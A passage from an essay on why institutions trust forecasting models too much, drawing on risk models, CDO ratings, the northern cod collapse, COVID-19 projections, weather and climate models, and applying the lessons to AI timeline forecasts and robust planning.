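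Regulators did test these models. According to the BIS, the test was meant to check whether a bank's 99% estimates covered 99% of its results. But a sound model should fail on only two or three days a year, and a year without a crash provides little evidence about what happens in one. In 2009 the Basel Committee conceded in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* that the rules did "not capture some key risks". It added a capital charge for the risk that borrowers default or lose their credit rating, and made banks repeat the calculation with data from a year of heavy losses.

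### Mortgage securities and the Gaussian copula

Before 2008 banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have used up the tranches below it. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) worked this way, and banks made many of them out of tranches from earlier pools. The safety of a senior tranche depends on how likely the loans are to default together.

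*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche that loses money only if both default. The chance of both defaulting is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the bonds always default together, in which case the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

The Gaussian copula, which David Li applied to credit in 2000, covers the cases in between. As *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) explains, it links borrowers' defaults through hidden variables that follow a bell curve. In the version with one common factor, each borrower's variable is:

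X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M stands for the state of the economy and is the same for everyone, Z is the borrower's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers. A borrower with a 10% chance of default does so when X falls in the lowest 10% of its distribution. For the two bonds, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% |
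| 0.8 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The assumed correlation matters far more in a large pool. Suppose each of many thousands of loans has a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of them default. With a correlation of 0.05, the chance of a loss to the senior tranche is about 1 in 9,000. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 1 in 23, even though each loan is as risky as before.

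The correlation was the model's weakest input. According to *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), analysts estimated it from a short period in which house prices were rising. Homeowners who struggled with their mortgages could still sell or refinance, so few defaulted at the same time. When prices fell across the United States, many defaulted at once.

Traders had evidence before then that something was wrong with the model. They often ran it backwards to find the correlation that would produce a tranche's market price, but for some tranches no correlation worked, and for others more than one did. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) reports that mathematicians at some banks raised concerns, but managers ignored them because past correlations were low and the business was profitable.

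Rating agencies gave the model its influence. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, and the agencies used copula methods to decide which tranches qualified. About 60% of these products worldwide received the top rating, AAA, compared with under 1% of corporate bonds. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) blames overreliance on models that did not account for defaults across the whole economy. Banks built their CDOs in much the same way, so one mistake affected many of them. More than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, but additional ratings provide little protection if they repeat the same error.

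In 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 fell to junk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) puts the eventual write-downs at $420 billion, out of $621 billion of CDOs issued.

### Northern cod

Fishery scientists cannot count the fish in the sea, so they estimate a stock from catches and research surveys. For northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, they also used how much trawlers caught per hour. A general formula for the catch rate is:

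catch rate = q × N^β

In the formula catch rate = qN^β, N is the number of fish and q measures how easily the boats catch them. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. But cod gather in dense shoals and trawler crews are good at finding them, so the catch rate can stay high while the stock shrinks, which makes β less than 1. If β is 0.5 and the stock falls by 75%, the catch rate only halves. A scientist who assumes β is 1 will think there are twice as many fish as there are, and a quota meant to take 20% of the stock will take 40%.

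*Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways overestimates contributed to overfishing. Optimistic assessments led directly to quotas that were too high. Optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged the industry to build too much capacity, which presumably made later cuts more painful. Oceans North, a campaign group that wants tighter limits today, claims in *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) that quotas were 30–50% too high from the late 1980s to 1992.

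The Canadian government's decisions added to the problems with the model. In 1989 a new assessment implied a cod quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government chose 235,000. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* describes non-scientific influences on what Canadian officials told the public about cod. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW, scientists were more certain by 1990 that the stock was declining, but they still disagreed about the cause. On 2 July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The stock did not begin to grow again until around 2010.

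Researchers still disagree about how much reliance on the trawlers' catch rates contributed to the collapse. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* notes that some supposed lessons of the collapse lack support in the data, and re-estimates the stock to test the one about catch rates. Estimates of today's stock also depend on the model. The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?* reports that two scientists used the same data as the Canadian government and got a different result.

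### COVID-19: a projection and a forecast

The most influential epidemic projections in Britain came from *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), an Imperial College London paper better known as Report 9. Its model simulates individual people, who can infect others at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any precautions. Multiplying three numbers gives roughly the same British figure. If 81% of 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected die, there are about 475,000 deaths.

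Ferguson and colleagues called this situation "unlikely" and also projected deaths in Britain if the government acted. They expected around 250,000 deaths with three months of measures to slow the spread. With stricter measures, including social distancing that started and stopped according to the number of patients in intensive care, they projected between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years. The projected number of deaths depended on how infectious the virus was, which measures the government chose and how early it acted.

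Many people nevertheless read the 510,000 as a forecast. Nobody can check it against what happened, because the government ordered a lockdown a week later and many people had already changed their behaviour. Over the next two years, Britain recorded about 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test, more than in any of the projections with strict measures. That comparison is not a fair test either, since the government's policy matched none of those projections and vaccination began within nine months. The report was also meant to influence policy, and Ferguson and colleagues wrote that it already had. If people avoid a disaster because of a projection, anyone who overlooks its conditions will think it was a failed forecast.

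American officials relied heavily on a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The White House's coronavirus coordinator cited it on television on 29 March 2020, according to IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as “the Chris Murray Model”* (2020). The model took the rise and fall of deaths in Wuhan and in Italian and Spanish cities, and worked out where each American state was on a similar curve. It did not simulate infection, as KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* explains.

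IHME's curve assumed that deaths would fall in America as they had in places with strict lockdowns. *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) objected that this was a statistical model "with no epidemiologic basis". The model's projections were also unstable. IHME projected 10,243 deaths in New York on 27 March and 15,546 three days later. Its national projection fell from about 81,000 in late March to 60,000 in early April, then rose to 68,000 a week later. The United States had 107,000 deaths by the end of May.

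Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends the 60,000 figure as a projection. IHME's website stated that the figure assumed "full social distancing" until the end of May, which most of the country never had. On that reading, the projection might have been right, and the White House misused it by citing the model to support much weaker measures. A governor deciding whether to order a lockdown needs projections with and without one, whereas a hospital manager buying ventilators needs a forecast of what will happen. IHME did not distinguish between the two. It called its model a forecasting model, and its director said, "We were willing to make a forecast".

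The assumption about distancing cannot explain the model's short-term errors, because people who die on a given day were usually infected weeks earlier. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's predictions of the next day's deaths in each state. In the first version of the model, actual deaths fell outside the 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states, depending on the day, compared with the expected 5% or so. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) found that 45.7% of the original model's predictions for New York State up to two weeks ahead fell outside their intervals.

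In April, IHME's intervals for the next day contained the outcome in 74% to 100% of states, mainly because IHME had made the intervals much wider. Its central predictions had not become more accurate. When a new version narrowed the intervals in early May, the share of states fell to 45%.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A university laboratory and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The Hub collected forecasts from many teams every week and combined them into one forecast, called an ensemble. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

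Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over 79 weeks. Their measure penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the outcome. For one interval, the score is:

width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each death outside the range adds 40 points to the score, and lower scores are better. If 210 people die, a forecast of 100 to 200 scores 100 + 40 × 10 = 500, and a forecast of 50 to 250 scores 200. The wider range scores better here, but it would have scored worse if 150 people had died.

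The table gives results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The baseline model assumed that next week's deaths would equal last week's.

| Model | Error compared with the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of all eligible models | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME-SEIR (a later IHME model) | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
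| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The ensemble had the lowest overall error, 39% below the baseline, even though it gave the best forecast less often than any other model. It was rarely far off, while every other model sometimes was. Nine of the 28 models did no better than the baseline.

Combining models did not remove the errors they shared. The models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling, so the ensemble did too. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Accuracy also fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Across the teams, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, error was roughly three to four times as high as for one-week forecasts.

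*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports better results for global models. The models from October 2020 had a median error of 7–13% after six weeks. Several of the researchers worked at IHME, which produced one of the models they evaluated. Cumulative or worldwide totals are usually easier to predict than weekly deaths in one state.

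### Weather forecasts

The useful range of weather forecasts has grown by about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast is now about as accurate as a three-day forecast was twenty years ago. Forecasters have also become better at judging their own uncertainty. When forecasters in Brier's 1950 sample gave rain a high probability, it rained much less often than they predicted. By the 1970s, American forecasters' probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

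A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless, probably after about two weeks. Since the early 1990s the main forecasting centres have therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting points. Forecasters can be fairly confident when the runs stay close together and less so when they spread out.

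Daily scoring helps the centres improve these models. A centre that issues a five-day forecast every day gets 365 results a year. It can run a new version beside the old one for months and adopt it only if it scores better. Satellites and faster computers also account for much of the improvement in forecasts, but without the scores nobody would know which changes to the models had helped.

### Climate projections

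Climate modellers have to wait decades to check a projection. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, four were too high and three were too low.

A projection can be wrong because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap:

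implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. McKitrick, an economist who often criticises climate models, likewise notes that emissions forecasts come from social and economic projections outside the climate model (McKitrick 2020).

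James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to Congress, is the best-known example. The scenario he thought most plausible projected about 54% too much warming, partly because its forcing grew 27% too fast. This was mostly because Hansen expected people to emit more methane and industrial gases than they did. After adjustment for the excess forcing (1.54 / 1.27), the projected warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

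The test is less demanding than "14 out of 17" suggests. A projection passed if the 95% range for the difference between it and the observations included zero, so uncertain observations made passing easier. Three of the 17 projections came from the same Hansen model. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the models were right "for mostly the right reasons". However, four projections from the 1970s were accurate partly because two mistakes cancelled out. Ignoring the time the oceans take to warm made the response too strong, and leaving out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide made the forcing too weak.

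Planners need accurate forecasts of carbon dioxide levels as well as accurate physics. Most of the projections overestimated those levels. A city that built its defences around Hansen's middle scenario would have prepared for too much warming by now, however good his model was.

### What AI forecasting has and lacks

Weather and climate models are built on known physics, which is their clearest advantage, and AI forecasting has very little that compares with it. Even scaling laws are only curves fitted to data, and they predict only a model's loss. The causal models of AI progress are more like the cod assessments, because their results depend on quantities that nobody can measure well.

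AI forecasters can check some of their predictions every few months, when new benchmark results and company revenues come out, and they have learned from doing so, as Todd did in 2025. They get no such feedback on their predictions of when AI will automate all research or whether it will then be safe. The case of value-at-risk is a reason not to assume that forecasters who do well on ordinary questions will also do well on extreme ones.

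Many groups forecast AI, but they rely on much of the same evidence, including METR's time horizons and its estimate of progress at Anthropic. The Forecast Hub's teams had much less in common, with different methods and data, and still made the same mistake at the start of each wave. A forecast based on different evidence, such as the tasks that AI completes inside ordinary businesses, would therefore add more than another version of the same model.

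AI forecasters often state their conditions clearly, but readers forget them. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, much as IHME's figure assumed a lockdown. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs projections with and without one.

Forecasters could also apply Hausfather and colleagues' method to an old model of AI progress, by putting in the actual growth in computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency and comparing the model's output with what AI can now do. If the two matched, the model's equations would deserve more trust and forecasters should work on predicting the inputs. If they didn't match, better estimates of inputs such as chip supply would not help. The method needs an output that people can measure as reliably as temperature, and time horizons fall well short of that.

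## Why institutions trust models too much

In most of these cases, somebody had good evidence against the model before the institution acted on it. Bonneville could compare its forecasts with actual demand every year, and AT&T's own researchers had published the true growth rate of the internet. Some of the reasons institutions give models too much weight begin with the people who make the forecasts, and others with the people who pass them on.

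### Ranges that are too narrow

People tend to be too sure of their own estimates, a bias psychologists call overprecision. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey measured it by surveying senior US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, then gave an 80% interval, with a one-in-ten chance of a return below it and the same chance of one above.

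Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the executives' intervals contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time. Even in the least volatile quarters, the share was 59%. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, but it would have needed to be 42.2 points wide to cover the middle 80% of actual yearly returns. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than that.

The narrow ranges explain nearly all of the misses. If returns follow a bell curve whose middle 80% spans 42.2 points, a 14.5-point range centered on the correct average will contain about 34% of them. Returns will then fall below the range about 33% of the time, not 10%, so a company that saves only enough to survive its finance chief's "one-in-ten" bad year will run short about one year in three.

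The study's evidence is limited because only 5–8% of the executives replied in a typical quarter, and its ten years of surveys cover only about ten separate years of returns, including the crash of 2008. However, Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of Japanese chief executives that used 50 years of surveys and found similar overprecision.

Experience improves forecasters' calibration only a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed executives who made several forecasts. Their central forecasts were right on average, but their ranges were far too narrow. According to Benefits Canada, executives whose range missed the outcome widened the next one by about 7.5 points but needed to add another 23.1. Even those with the longest records never became well calibrated.

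Overprecision may also affect spending. The executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more. This doesn't prove that overprecision caused the spending, because ambitious companies may prefer to hire confident finance chiefs.

AI forecasters give very wide ranges for distant dates, but their ranges for the next few months can still be too narrow. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder had an 80% interval that covered 43 years. In the same month, even Kokotajlo's model runs gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's report implied by November. A planner who reads only the median also loses the benefit of a wide range.

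### Mistaking the model for the world

The range of a simulation's results usually reflects uncertainty about its inputs, but not about whether its equations are correct. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean the imaginary world where the equations are correct. If 15% of runs reach a milestone before 2028, a planner who treats 15% as the real chance is assuming that the model leaves out nothing important.

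A small error in the equations can matter more than any error in the inputs. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with fish in a pond. Let r be the population as a share of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that it changes each week by this rule:

next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule is slightly different:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

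When both rules start from the same value, their results after one week never differ by more than 0.005, which is half a percent of the pond's capacity. The table follows a pond that starts exactly 30% full, so the input has no error.

| Week | Modeller's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| 11 | 16.6% | 90.5% |

Running the model many times does not solve the problem. Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from 1,024 slightly different starting points, as a weather centre would. With the true rule, the spread of results remained a good guide to the real population. With the modeller's rule, the results matched the true ones well for four weeks but hardly overlapped with them by week eight. The modeller would have given high probabilities to the wrong populations and almost none to the real one.

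Frigg and colleagues conclude that even a slight structural error compromises the probabilities from any nonlinear model (one whose outputs are not proportional to its inputs). Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that this conclusion is much too broad. In climate models, small changes to the equations usually make little difference to the results, and neither the mathematics nor the example of fish in a pond shows that most models are as sensitive to small errors as the pond model. They think modellers have to check each case.

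They also concede that structural errors can be serious. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the main European weather model correctly predicted that it would head towards New York, while its American counterpart predicted that it would head out to sea. Small differences in the models' structure mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. In another of their examples, an atmospheric model could not produce the ozone hole, whatever its starting conditions, until scientists added the chemical reactions that occur on polar clouds.

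A missing mechanism is probably a bigger danger for AI forecasts than sensitivity to tiny errors. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI after finding a better algorithm. When Lifland and colleagues added it, the model gave a somewhat slower takeoff. No range of values for the old inputs could have accounted for this omission, and the group warned that there might be similar ones it hadn't thought of.

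Thompson and Smith suggest two ways out of model-land. One is to test a model repeatedly against new outcomes, which is possible for tasks like weather forecasting. The other is for experts to judge how far to trust the model and state its known limits, which is necessary for tasks like long-range climate projection, where repeated testing isn't possible. The UN's climate panel took the second approach in 2013. Its models gave a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. That raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to about 33%.

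The AI Futures authors make similar adjustments. A simple way to write one is:

adjusted chance = (1 − s) × chance from the model + s × chance if the model is wrong

Here s is the probability that the model is seriously wrong. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%. He did not use this formula, but it would give the same figures if s were 20% and the chances if the model is wrong were 20% and 40% respectively.

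Forecasters who adjust a model's results by judgment can also restore the answer they preferred before they built the model. They can reduce this risk by giving a reason for each change, which outsiders can then dispute. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland set his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He moved TED-AI earlier because the model left out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy.

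### Counting the same evidence twice

A date seems more reliable when several methods give it. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating to the Automated Coder "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they would produce, so he had not consciously steered the methods towards agreement.

But the three methods all relied on his guesses and shared almost all of the AI Futures Model. They differed only in whether they used time horizons, revenue or coding speed-ups to set one threshold. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three methods would provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Their agreement is still some evidence, because a company's revenue comes from customers and time horizons come from tests.

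The November revision allows a rough check. Suppose Kokotajlo had three independent methods of equal quality that all put the Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028. A fourth method with equal weight would move the average by only a quarter of the gap between its date and theirs. To bring the forecast forward by a year, it would have to give a date of late 2024, which had already passed. Yet Lifland and colleagues all moved to 2027, mainly because of METR's report, so they evidently gave it far more weight than a fourth equal method would get. This could be right, since METR had seen inside the company, but it means that the earlier agreement had left the date largely unsettled.

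Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. Later in the report, they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly, he thinks, because he was spending time with people who expected it sooner. In February 2025, Kokotajlo added a year to his own median, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed. Listening to colleagues is sensible, but a reader who treats the resulting forecasts as independent will count some of the same reasoning twice.

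Sarma and colleagues have a good defence, because the researchers who answer a large survey mostly don't work on timelines, and many probably never read the AI Futures Project's posts. Surveys, markets and models may all have moved because AI improved quickly, in which case their agreement is a correct response to the same news. Their agreement is evidence that AI has been progressing faster than people expected, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular date, because the methods may all extend recent progress too far, or not far enough.

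A planner can test whether forecasts agree only because they share evidence by asking which ones would change if that evidence proved wrong. For example, if METR withdrew its estimate for Anthropic, most of the dates in the November update would have to change.

### How caveats disappear

A forecast usually loses some of its conditions each time someone repeats it. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and the other *AI 2027* forecasters had delayed their forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s. The *Irish Examiner* reprinted a *Guardian* story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

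The comparison mixed two kinds of number. The old date was the single year the forecasters thought most likely, not their median, while the new one came from the AI Futures Model with every input set at its median. The new date also used Lifland's inputs, which were the website's default, rather than Kokotajlo's. The table uses the medians that the AI Futures Project published to correct these reports.

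| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Date for autonomous coding in the press | 2027 | Early 2030s |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The 2027 date also had a basis, since it had been Kokotajlo's median for about two years, until early 2025, but he had dropped it before publication. By January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, earlier than the date in the press.

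More of the caveat was lost as other outlets retold the story. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from Romania's Antena 3, still explained that 2027 had been the "most likely" date and that some team members expected a later one. *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, from Croatia's tportal, kept part of that explanation in the article, but its headline said that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027, although even in the scenario AI does not turn on people before 2030. *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*, from the trade publication Capacity, called 2027 a "central estimate", which many readers would take to mean the median.

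The forecasters share the blame. They put the year in the scenario's title. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, they considered setting the story a year later but decided it was not worth the extra work. The AI Futures Project admits that it did not display its old medians or its new most likely year prominently. After the critic titotal criticized the project's first model in detail, it also conceded that a graph it had shared on social media did not closely match the model's typical path.

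A minister with five minutes to read a briefing cannot take in a full probability distribution, so somebody has to simplify it. The simplified version can still keep the main caveat. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, 一色 (2026), a Japanese technology editor, gave the model's new dates and explained in one sentence that they were representative values and that nothing was certain to arrive then. In November, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that METR had written "We guess" before its figure for how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. The article also gave the wider range of speed-ups that other assumptions produced.

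When forecasts lose their caveats, people can become too relaxed as well as too alarmed. Someone who read in January that the AI forecasts had slipped to the 2030s may have concluded that they had plenty of time. By April, the forecasts had moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project subtitled the April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", but a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original headline.

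### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI can affect its development by influencing investment, research and law. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a similar effect in finance in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. At first, market prices often differed from the formula's. Traders in Chicago then carried sheets of calculated prices onto the trading floor, bought options that looked cheap and sold those that looked expensive. By the mid-1980s, market prices fitted the formula closely.

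The fit between the formula and the market ended with the crash of October 1987. Some large investors had been using option theory to decide how much to sell as prices fell, and their selling probably made the crash worse. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the simple formula implies. MacKenzie argues that using the formula first made the market more like the model and may later have made it less like it. The earlier fit was also partly due to trading becoming cheaper and easier, which brought real markets closer to the formula's assumptions.

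Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target in a similar way. Chip companies planned their research around it because they expected competitors to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Reflexivity also makes forecasts harder to score. Suppose AI will arrive in ten years if everyone expects ten years, but an earlier forecast attracts investment and brings the date forward:

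actual wait = 4 + 0.6 × forecast wait

Someone who forecasts five years will see AI arrive in seven and look nearly right. Now suppose an early forecast leads governments to slow AI down instead:

actual wait = 16 − 0.6 × forecast wait

In the second case, the same five-year forecast leads to AI arriving after 13 years, so the forecast looks badly wrong. A reassuring forecast of 15 years would lead to complacency, and AI would arrive in seven. The forecaster could understand the technology equally well in both cases.

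Gary Marcus believes that warnings about AI have mainly sped up AI development, by giving AI companies free publicity and helping to convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He adds that dramatic predictions drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime, and that people may ignore later warnings if the early ones prove false.

Part of his case rests on the belief that the predictions were far too early, which is harder to defend after the advances of 2026. But his main charge doesn't depend on that belief, because an accurate warning can also start a race. Governments and investors who believe a technology will be powerful have a reason to want it first. JD Vance's answer about China after reading *AI 2027* is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that the scenario changed American policy.

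The best reply is that warnings also prompt precautions. Sarma and colleagues think that shared expectations about timing can help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation. The AI Futures Project has tried to encourage such precautions by publishing proposals for regulating AI in August 2026, the month before Kokotajlo testified to the Senate. So far this shows what the forecasters want, but not that they have changed what governments do. Marcus has also not shown that the warnings caused the race, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

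### What forecasters stand to gain

AI companies have an interest in forecasts of rapid progress, and they can influence the measurements that other forecasters depend on. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, mathematicians who had contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted to a popular ranking a version of Llama 4 that it had specially tuned for conversation and that differed substantially from the one it released to the public. A forecaster who extended a trend through such scores would be relying partly on the companies' choices, though neither case proves that AI was progressing more slowly than it seemed.

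Independent forecasters can benefit too, since a striking date usually gets more attention than a cautious one. Something similar may happen inside companies. Ben-David and colleagues describe a theory that overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers stay in mid-level positions. Boards and ministers may therefore hear mostly from people who took large risks and happened to succeed.

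These incentives are a reason to doubt what interested people claim, but they are not evidence that AI will improve more slowly than those people say. In 2021, Lifland reasonably suspected that the people who chose to work on AI safety were more likely than others to expect AGI soon, so he discounted their views and put his own median at about 2060. A year later he moved it to about 2050, after AI had done much better on two benchmarks than he and other forecasters had predicted. By April 2025 his median was 2031.

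## Planning so that a wrong forecast does less damage

Institutions can correct some of the habits that make them trust models too much, but that will not make the arrival of advanced AI predictable. They can also choose plans that still work acceptably if the forecast is wrong. Military analysts, flood managers and central bankers have developed several ways to do this.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

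Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about military models. In April 1982 a British fleet set out to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed an answer, which is that even a model that predicts badly can help to show when a plan would fail. The procedure has five steps:

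1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, the actions open to them and the things they are unsure about. Analysts build or borrow a model that connects these.
2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain inputs.
3. A program searches the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
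4. The decision-makers consider how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.
5. They revise the plan and test it again.

A forecaster who runs a causal model of AI 10,000 times counts the runs that reach a milestone before 2028. An analyst using robust decision making would look at the runs in which a plan fails and identify what they have in common. For example, a retraining scheme might fail whenever AI automates most office work within three years of the first visible job losses. Ministers can discuss how to fix the scheme without agreeing on how likely such rapid automation is.

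In an early application, RAND analysts compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both, and neither. They tested each policy in 1,611 futures that differed in 30 uncertain inputs. Every future matched the record of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, yet projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and subsidies performed best across the range of futures.

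The search cannot reveal weaknesses that come from mechanisms missing from the model, such as retraining time, which the AI Futures Model once lacked. There is also little evidence on how much the method improves real decisions.

### Keeping later options open

Many policies stop working as conditions change. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call the point at which a policy no longer meets its goals an adaptation tipping point. Planners using their method estimate when each possible action will reach this point and which actions could follow. They often draw the result like a metro map, with actions as lines and the points for switching between them as stations. A good first action keeps several later actions available. The finished plan contains the first actions, the long-term options and the signals for choosing between them.

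The signals developed from earlier work on signposts. After the Cold War, planners for the US Army listed the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved wrong, then watched for signs, or signposts, that one was failing. Haasnoot (2012) describes how later planners added triggers, which are stated conditions for reconsidering a policy. A signpost helps only if planners can still change course, and the Washington utilities' reactor contracts did not allow that.

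London's flood defences are an example of this method. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, began with maintaining and improving the existing defences, and left open whether to upgrade the Thames Barrier later or build a new one. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to choose the long-term option by about 2040 and have it working by 2070.

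Planners have decades to respond to sea level rise but may have only months to respond to changes in AI. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 30,000-fold in five years. Planners therefore need to review an AI plan much more often, and they have to start early on whatever takes longest to build.

### An invented example

Suppose a government has to decide how to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It can spend £30 billion on full preparations now, wait, or spend £10 billion on a first stage and another £10 billion if a signpost shows that such AI is close. The table gives invented total costs, in billions of pounds, including any damage that the preparations fail to prevent.

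| Policy | AI arrives in 2027 | AI arrives in the 2030s | Progress levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Act in stages | 60 | 20 | 10 |

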